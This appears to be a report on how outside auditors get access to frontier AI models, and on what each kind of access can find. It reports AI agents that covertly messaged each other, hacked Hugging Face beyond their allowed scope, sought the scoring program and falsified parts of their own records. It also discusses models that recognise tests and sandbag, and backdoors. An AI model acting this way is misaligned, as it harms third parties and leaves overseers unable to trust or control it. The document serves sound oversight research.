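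Access also depends on who is investigating. According to *AI Forensics*, the typical white-box investigator is the model's owner, and the typical grey-box investigator is a business customer. An outside regulator called in after an incident typically starts with black-box access and needs the owner's cooperation to get more. However, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never appears in a company's controlled tests.

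### Information and time

An evaluator also needs information about the model and enough time to examine it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates model access, information and time, then combines them into three access levels (ALs), each of which includes everything in the one before. These levels describe what an evaluator receives, unlike Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a finding deserves.

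| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the model | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training; raw reasoning text; power to switch filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; unrestricted fine-tuning; full access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from training; general statements about internal tests; details of safeguards | Methods behind the internal tests; settings for tools | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; rules on staff access |
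| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A release that depends on the result |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row gives Charnock and colleagues' reading of the EU's Code of Practice. They report that it calls for "appropriate" access without defining what this means in practice, and they warn that following best practice would not necessarily be enough to comply with the Code.

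Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than paying customers get, because customers can't turn off the filters or try a version of the model that wasn't trained to refuse. But developers have not always allowed enough time. Outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious faults, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier developer that had allowed more than 20 days and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

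A developer can sometimes make up for limited time by giving an evaluator more access. Word probabilities, for example, let an evaluator estimate a model's abilities from fewer samples. But a thousand pages of internal reports are little use to someone with five days. Charnock and colleagues also doubt that different kinds of access can generally substitute for each other. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An evaluator whose only access to the model itself was its outputs would struggle to find one, even after reading all the training data.

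### The dispute of 2024

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, because an auditor can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one in 100,000 prompts. An auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. If only one phrase triggers the behaviour, trying more random prompts hardly helps.

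With gradients, the auditor can search for a prompt that produces a harmful answer instead of guessing, by repeatedly changing the prompt to make that answer more likely. Researchers used this method on models with public weights to develop attacks that also worked on closed models, including some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Fine-tuning can also bring back dangerous abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

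Casper and colleagues also argue that a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. To show that a model doesn't flatter its users' political views, black-box tests can only accumulate conversations in which it didn't. If an auditor could show that nothing in the model's activations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be much stronger evidence that the model would not tailor its answers to their politics.

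Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, start with what an auditor can learn from a model's outputs. The same training data and methods can produce many different models, so an auditor establishes how the model on sale behaves by questioning it, not by inspecting the data and methods. The auditor can put the same questions to every company's product, and repeat them after a redesign, without seeing any trade secrets. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts.

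However, they call black-box access a minimum and accept that it can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. In one of their examples, Facebook's ranking system in about 2017 gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. The company did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the formula might have asked about it much earlier.

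Cen and Alur would decide how much more access an auditor needs by treating the audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, sets an acceptable risk of wrongly rejecting it, and works out what evidence would be enough to reject it. As in court, whoever wants to overturn the presumption has to prove the case, so the choice of presumption affects how the two sides bargain over access. If a contract presumes that a model is safe, an auditor without the weights may be unable to prove otherwise, whereas presuming that it is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise gives the developer a reason to grant access.

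The two papers disagree less than they first seem to, since neither considers black-box access enough for every audit. But Cen and Alur wrote that the results of a black-box AI audit were "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, whereas members of a hiring committee could misreport their preferences to an auditor. That assumption was reasonable for software that sorts job applications, but it is not safe for newer models that can tell when somebody is testing them.

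### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its argument on this problem. Several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have written in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test. In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of the model o3 to see whether such thoughts affected its behaviour. Removing them raised o3's rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

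A model can also recognise a test without saying so in writing. In the activations of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found signs of unstated recognition 6.5 per cent of the time, while the model put its recognition into words 0.8 per cent of the time. A newer tool that translates activations into readable text found such signs 16 per cent of the time.

Apollo concludes that evaluators need access to raw reasoning text, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. Some developers can suppress a model's internal signal that it is in a test, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it wants them to get whatever access the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. This would be a good contract term because the standard would rise as the developer's own methods improve.

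The o3 result is hard to dismiss, even though Apollo tests models for frontier developers and would benefit from better access. Apollo's advice that evaluators should assume models always recognise tests goes further than its figures support. Still, an auditor who sees only outputs can't tell which conversations were affected, so a clean result could come from a safe model or from one that noticed the test. The o3 experiment also required only the power to edit a model's reasoning, which is a much smaller concession than handing over the weights.

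An auditor could instead look for this recognition inside the model. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes training a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict whether the model is in a test or in ordinary use. If the probe does consistently better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests. That would give the auditor reason not to rely on good behaviour there, though it would not prove misconduct.

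An auditor may miss a problem even with access to a model's internals. In the 2025 experiment with a planted goal, the successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell how much each helped. The results of a later contest were much less encouraging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes that contest, which the UK's AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Two scored below their real ability on some tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing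 a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

The probes detected one sandbagger across many tests, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them. Training worked better, since a single correct example brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. That uncertainty would not matter for many safety audits, because an auditor who wants to know the most harm a model can do could fine-tune it and then run the test, without deciding whether it had been sandbagging.

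The contest involved one team of auditors and a few models that people had trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues say that models that learned to hide their abilities in some other way could be easier or harder to catch. Still, the result is a reason to avoid a clause that provides activations but forbids fine-tuning, since fine-tuning was the auditors' most effective technique.

### Three simulated audits

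Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what each of these resources adds to an audit. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 case for starting with black-box access. The three researchers trained a probe to carry out three kinds of audit in place of a human auditor. They varied how far into the model the probe had access, how much data it had, and its size, which stood in for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

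| Audit question | Models audited | Data | Size of the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness: how differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 queries per estimate | 500–200,000 parameters |
| Manipulation: did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 queries per model | 500–100,000 parameters |
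| Lies: is this reply a lie? | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100–3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200–30,000 parameters |

Each classifier took five numbers and gave a yes-or-no answer. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only that answer. The next level added the raw score behind it, and further levels added the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation) one at a time, from the output back towards the input. For the language models, the probe first received the text of the reply, then a summary of the word probabilities, and then the hidden layers.

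#### Fairness

The fairness gap is the difference between the model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average for group 1 − average for group 2 |

If a lender's model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, the gap is 0.15. A larger probe reduced the average error in estimating the gap by 0.02 to 0.10. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

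#### Manipulation

For the other two audits, Goyal and colleagues measured success by the chance that the probe would rate a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

When the probe saw only yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5 at detecting manipulation, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it still contained traces of the input the model had really processed. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference. A developer that wanted to cheat on this kind of audit could therefore offer unlimited black-box queries without much increasing its risk of being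 caught.

#### Lies

The probe needed some access to the model's internals to detect lies, but not much. Access to the first hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers and about 0.06 with them. On average, the probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly worse than the 0.92 it scored with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Making the probe 25 times as large raised the score by at most 0.035.

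The averages conceal large differences between models. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. Mistral was also the only model for which extra data could make up for the missing layers. A regulator that based an access rule on tests of one company's model could require far too little access from another company.

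#### When one resource replaces another

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes replace one another, and that the two sides of an audit could bargain over all three. A hospital that wants to know whether a model treats two groups of patients alike could give up access to the model's internals in return for many free queries. A customer that suspects a developer of misreporting its model's answers should refuse that deal. Charnock and colleagues' doubts about substitution seem right for audits that look for manipulation, or for the backdoors they had in mind, but too strong for audits of fairness.

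### From the simulation to a real audit

The lie-detection experiment also gives reason for caution about real audits. The probe was trained on models instructed to lie. With full access and all the data, it averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on kinds it had not seen. It did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral when the lie consisted of giving a different answer from the model's usual one to a harmful request. Training on more transcripts usually made the probe slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, probably because it became too specialised. An auditor looking for deception in a frontier model will rarely have a few thousand labelled examples of the lie in question.

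Real audits differ from the simulation in other ways. The charts that compare resources show the best of 64 attempts, whereas an auditor usually gets one attempt and no answer key. The classifiers handled five numbers, while a frontier model may handle whole documents and operate software. The developer in the manipulation test cheated in only one way, by answering the auditor's question with the model's response and activations for a different input. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to catch a developer that fabricated the activations. The scores are not an upper limit, however, because a better method might get more out of the same resources.

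The simulation also didn't test fine-tuning or access to weights, training data or internal documents. Several of these need far more computing power than a small probe does. *AI Integrity* (2026) reports that white-box methods can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss, but that thorough audits of models with hundreds of billions of parameters are expensive to run. An evaluator with a right to fine-tune a frontier model would probably have to use the developer's chips, and the right could be unusable if the contract didn't say who would provide them.

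The exact numbers are therefore a poor guide to a real contract. The broad pattern is more likely to hold because it has a plausible explanation. An auditor can answer questions about average outputs from the outputs themselves, but may not be able to tell from them what produced them.

### What the developer could lose

The most detailed study of the developer's side is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluators. Google supported the project. The study rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm, based on the experts' judgement rather than a count of incidents.

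The most serious loss would be the model's weights, and Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft. Their most relevant example is from February 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model and the full model, including the weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Most of their other examples involve employees, criminals or ordinary users, so there is little evidence so far of auditors leaking weights, but there have also been very few white-box audits in which they could.

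Trade secrets can leak without anyone copying a file. An evaluator who has studied one developer's training methods may unintentionally carry that knowledge to the next client. Even the probabilities a model assigns to words can help an outsider work out its size and parts of its design. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater danger, since developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that auditors might add a little to an existing risk.

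Training data and logs may also contain things people wrote without expecting an auditor to read them. The RUSI study rates access to training data as carrying a high risk of accidental exposure. Keeping auditors away from the data would not remove that risk, because researchers have extracted training data through the ordinary customer interface, as Goyal and colleagues note.

Every type of access that Hurel and colleagues examined carries some risk. They rate plain querying as high-risk when it is used to find ways round a model's safeguards, since someone who finds one could misuse or leak it. The riskiest type is permission to alter the model, which includes the fine-tuning that worked best in the sandbagging contest. A developer could remove much of that risk by giving the auditor a separate copy that no customer will use and deleting it afterwards. The copy would still be dangerous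 while it existed, particularly if the auditor had trained away its refusals.

Some of the most likely failures are ordinary security lapses. Hurel and colleagues single out stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation ends, because these make every other risk worse. The theft of METR's key to public models was a mild example. A developer that refuses evaluators access to activations but leaves their old accounts open has its priorities wrong.

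### Rooms, remote access and stages

#### On-site rooms

The safest way to give an auditor access to the weights is in a secure room at the developer's premises, where the auditor can work directly on the model and leave with only approved notes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors, more than 300 people from about 80 countries, already accept comparable conditions. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site work for AI too, but consider it hard to arrange without a similar agency, because governments may fear that foreign auditors are spies. An American auditor visiting an American company should have less trouble, and METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices in 2026.

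These security measures take up the auditor's time and reduce its independence. The auditor has to travel, use the developer's machines and perhaps rebuild its own tools on them. The developer can see which files the auditor opens. In the Paddington case, the judge would not let the company supervise the auditor at work. An AI developer has a stronger argument for supervision, since a stolen model is much more dangerous than a copied invoice, but the developer could watch for copying without reading the auditor's notes.

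#### Secure remote access

Auditors with remote access can use most of the same techniques without travelling. The auditor sends a procedure to the developer's servers, which run it on the weights and return the result. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which the auditor develops its tests on a mock model and then submits them to run on the real one.

The auditor can do only what the interface allows, and some requests are unsafe to allow. For instance, multiplying a model's weights by certain activations may reveal enough to reconstruct them. The developer will sometimes refuse a request for good reason and sometimes just to obstruct the audit. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for adjudicating such objections, and an audit clause should say who decides and how quickly.

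Better technology might reduce the need for trust. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell found that methods for computing on encrypted data, which hide the unencrypted original from the auditor, were far from ready for modern language models. They thought sealed areas of a processor were the most promising option but did not know whether these could handle models with billions of parameters. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still considered such tools too inefficient for reliable use at scale.

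#### Staged disclosure

Under staged disclosure, the auditor starts with limited access and gets more as the need becomes clear. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving each evaluator only the access its task requires, based on the scope of the work or the evaluator's security clearance. This is sensible when the task is narrow. But an auditor searching for hidden faults may have to justify looking at the activations before seeing the evidence that would justify it. Each new request also uses up some of the 20 days.

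A contract could avoid this by setting the triggers in advance. For example, if a model mentions being in a test in more than an agreed share of conversations, the developer would have to provide activations within three days and extend the audit by a week.

Hurel and colleagues also list smaller controls, many of them standard in other industries. They can still cost an auditor a good deal:

| Control | What it protects against | What it can cost the auditor |
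| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging and reviewing sessions | Theft through a long series of queries | The developer learns which tests to prepare for |
| Destroying data afterwards | Leaks from the auditor's own computers | No evidence if the developer later disputes a finding |
| Accounts that expire automatically | Forgotten or stolen logins | No chance to follow up a late discovery |
| Non-compete clauses on intellectual property | Know-how passing to a rival | Possibly, a ban on auditing other developers |
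| Reporting dangerous abilities to the developer within hours | Misuse before there is a fix | Less control over when others find out |

The non-compete clause needs the most careful drafting. There are so few frontier developers that an evaluator barred from working for a developer's rivals might not stay in business. The parties could reduce some of the other problems by giving the session logs and a sealed copy of the evidence to a third party. The developer could then investigate a suspected theft, and the auditor could defend a disputed finding, without either controlling the record.

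### The findings that would settle it

The most useful experiment would plant several kinds of fault, including hidden goals, in a frontier model and give it to separate teams at AL1, AL2 and AL3. Other teams should be able to fine-tune the model without seeing its activations, or see its weights without the training data. Each arrangement would need several teams, so that one unusually good auditor would not skew the results. If the AL2 teams found nearly everything that the AL3 teams did, developers would have a strong case for withholding activations. If only the AL3 teams found the hidden goals, a customer or government that accepted less access would be paying for an audit that could not detect them.

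Developers could test Apollo's argument with fairly little effort by running the same safety tests twice, once normally and once while suppressing the model's internal signs that it recognises a test, and letting an outsider compare the results. A negligible difference across several generations of models would support Cen and Alur's preference for starting with black-box tests, while a large one would rule out relying on such tests in audits for deception. Researchers would also need to show that probes can detect kinds of lie they were not trained on. If probe scores stay near 0.67, access to activations will be much less useful to auditors than evaluators hope.

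Assessing the security risk of audits requires a record of incidents. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to collect data on which threats actually occur and which controls work. That record should include minor failures as well as thefts, and compare auditors with employees who have similar access. Several years of white-box audits with nothing worse than a few stolen passwords would make it hard to refuse access on security grounds. A single theft of frontier weights through an auditor would weigh heavily against granting access, because improving the controls afterward could not recover the weights.

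## What an invited investigation could and could not check

Even an auditor with full access to a model's internals may depend on the developer's permission. Developers have mostly preferred to grant access this way, while their critics want auditors to have a right that a developer can't withdraw. The best test so far of what auditors can achieve by permission is METR and Redwood Research's investigation, published in August 2026, of a hacking attack by OpenAI's AI agents.

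In early July OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and most of the attackers seem to have been seeking information about the program that would score their work. They generally understood that the attack was out of bounds, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

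### The terms

OpenAI asked for the outside investigation, and Platformer describes the access as voluntary. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the main terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which OpenAI had agreed at the start to let them do. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

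The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. This question was fair, but it was also the most likely to shift some of the blame to the people who wrote the test. The investigators found that ExploitGym had contributed, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be attacked in the way the exercise requires, which drives agents to look for ways to cheat.

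OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that the report notes any other redaction important to their conclusions. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

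### What was out of scope

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI said that a model had first gained administrator access to the system that carried the messages on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and after 13 July they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not examine either of these activities, or check whether a model had gained administrator access to the message system before 26 June.

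METR had published a list of questions that an investigation like this might cover. The agreement left out three of them: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

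As a result, the report describes in detail what the agents did in about a week of July but says very little about whether OpenAI could stop them from doing it again. A company that relied on OpenAI, or feared being the next target, would probably care more about the second question. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and suggest improvements. But OpenAI chose these advisers, and they were working for OpenAI.

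### How the access grew

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July and started with about 80 transcripts. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full copy of the message board, which reached them late on the final day. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions from what they had seen.

On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of records, but offered to continue without it if their report could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted that offer, explaining that the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble, and invited them back to work on what they had.

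During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they measured how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found three, and OpenAI later found six. A larger test by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

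OpenAI invited the investigators back a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected these with a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. They repeated their test with 100 new messages and matched 99 to an agent in the collection, though in six cases they couldn't find the exact action. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they concluded they now had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

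The message board was a clever way to test for missing records because it served as a second count, as SoundScan's sales figures had for Meat Loaf. It was a weaker check than SoundScan, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records. OpenAI had also copied the board on 20 July, by which time the agents could probably alter it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had done so but could not rule it out.

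The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified small parts of their own records, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. If OpenAI had not invited them back, their report would have missed this and covered less than a third of the activity. They would have said plainly that their coverage was partial, but they couldn't have made OpenAI hand over the rest.

### Evidence the investigators could not test

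About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators were never able to question. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could rerun the exercise with different instructions to see whether the model would behave the same way.

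Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the attackers. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to take the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one summary failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

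Using another company's model might have made the analysis more independent, but it could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. A model with public weights, running on OpenAI's own computers, would have avoided that problem, though it would probably have been less capable. With more time, people could also have checked more of the analysis by hand.

### An excellent precedent, or a narrow one

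Wijk and colleagues say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents, and they have good grounds for giving OpenAI credit. OpenAI gave outside investigators access about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, while its own inquiry was still going on. Its staff answered questions freely, and it raised the limit on how fast the investigators could run its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A willing developer can move much faster than an unwilling company bound by contract, as Disney was to the producers of *Home Improvement*.

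Critics thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow, and Senator Blumenthal's office objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms. The critics were right that the questions were too narrow. The agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems, which was arguably more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that break-in.

The investigators provide some of the best evidence against relying on invitations. In a footnote, they say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, but a reader can't tell which passages they softened because of this concern.

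### The same terms in a royalty contract

The table compares OpenAI's terms with those that royalty owners usually negotiate.

| Term | OpenAI's invitation | Royalty clause | Would an enforceable right have changed it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts the audit | OpenAI | The holder, by written notice | Yes |
| Period covered | 18 days, set by OpenAI | Often one to three years, fixed in advance | Yes |
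| Subject | Seven agreed questions | Whether the payer has followed the contract | Only within the purpose stated in the clause |
| Records | Those OpenAI shared, with more on request | Those the clause covers, such as ledgers and contracts | Yes, if the records still existed |
| Time allowed | Two days, later six | Up to 60 days in Disney's contract | Yes |
| Cost | No fee, and $400,000 of free credits | The holder pays, unless the shortfall passes a threshold | Yes, probably to the holder's disadvantage |
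| Report | Public, after OpenAI's redactions | Confidential, for the holder | Fewer redactions, but also fewer readers |
| Next audit | Only if OpenAI invites one | Usually available once a year | Yes |

A contractual right to investigate would have helped most by widening the period investigators could examine and the records they could obtain. If a bank's contract had let it investigate any security incident in the previous two years, it could have demanded the records from May and from after 13 July. To withhold them, OpenAI would have had to persuade a court that they were irrelevant. The bank could also have insisted on a complete set of transcripts from the start, without first having to prove that most were missing.

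A contractual audit might have had a different and less welcome focus. A clause about OpenAI's security obligations would probably have covered its safeguards and the extent of the breach, which the investigators couldn't examine. But it might not have covered how the agents reasoned or why they cooperated, which was most of what the investigators did examine. A duty of confidence would probably also have stopped the bank from publishing its findings. Royalty clauses protect the holder's money, so audits under them rarely produce anything like the 91 pages that METR and Redwood published.

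A bank would also have had to pay for the analysis. The credits alone cost about as much as a whole audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels. And OpenAI's researchers might have been less forthcoming with an auditor gathering evidence for a claim against their employer.

A contractual right to audit, however well drafted, could not have restored the records that the agents had falsified or the activity missing from the transcripts. It could have required OpenAI to keep better records in future, as the tram contract required Thales to keep its papers for 12 years. It could also require a developer to preserve the model after an incident and let an auditor question it in a secure setting. Neither requirement would have shortened the transcripts or made the agents that read them more reliable.

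Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so undeveloped. Companies do not make standard claims about this risk that an outsider could show to be true or false, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Her objection is strong when an auditor has to predict what a future model will do, but much weaker after an incident, when many of the questions are about what happened and the answers may be in the logs.

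### What Anthropic has offered since

Anthropic has given METR broader access to investigate the break-ins by its own models. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. These terms would have solved two of the main problems at OpenAI, the restricted dates and the shortage of time. If the agreement is legally binding, METR may have an audit right of its own for those eight weeks, but after that it will need Anthropic's consent again.

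In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems, and says that METR will publish its risk assessments. Five days later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had agreed to on older terms. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. A developer can evidently improve the terms of an invitation within weeks, but it remains free to make them worse.

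Better access for investigators has not let the public see more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

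Anthropic's reason is plausible, since an evaluator with an employee's access will learn things that competitors would like to know. But readers have to take METR's word for how well the hidden evidence supports its conclusions. A right to inspect would not solve this, because an auditor with the right to see a document can still be forbidden to publish it.

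## Who chooses and pays the auditor

When much of the evidence in an audit stays secret, outsiders have to rely on the auditor's judgement, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Supporters of self-commissioned audits would have the developer do both. A royalty owner usually chooses and pays the auditor itself. The holder of an audit right could also let somebody else choose the auditor but keep the right to demand the audit and enforce that demand.

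An auditor who wants more work has a reason to please whoever assigns it, and can often do so without lying. Suppose one reasonable test shows that a developer's filter stops 88 per cent of harmful requests, and another shows 96 per cent. An auditor who leads with the second figure says nothing false and is more likely to be hired again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

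### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to change this incentive comes from an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

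The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI law. Auditors needed a certificate, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

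The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly selected the other 233 for new ones, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
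4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. The colleges' readings showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as being in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading looks plausible and attracts little attention. Across all the pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the law.

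The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement can't have come simply from attracting more honest auditors. The new rules didn't eliminate false reports, though. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants in the suspicious band for particles, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat readings.

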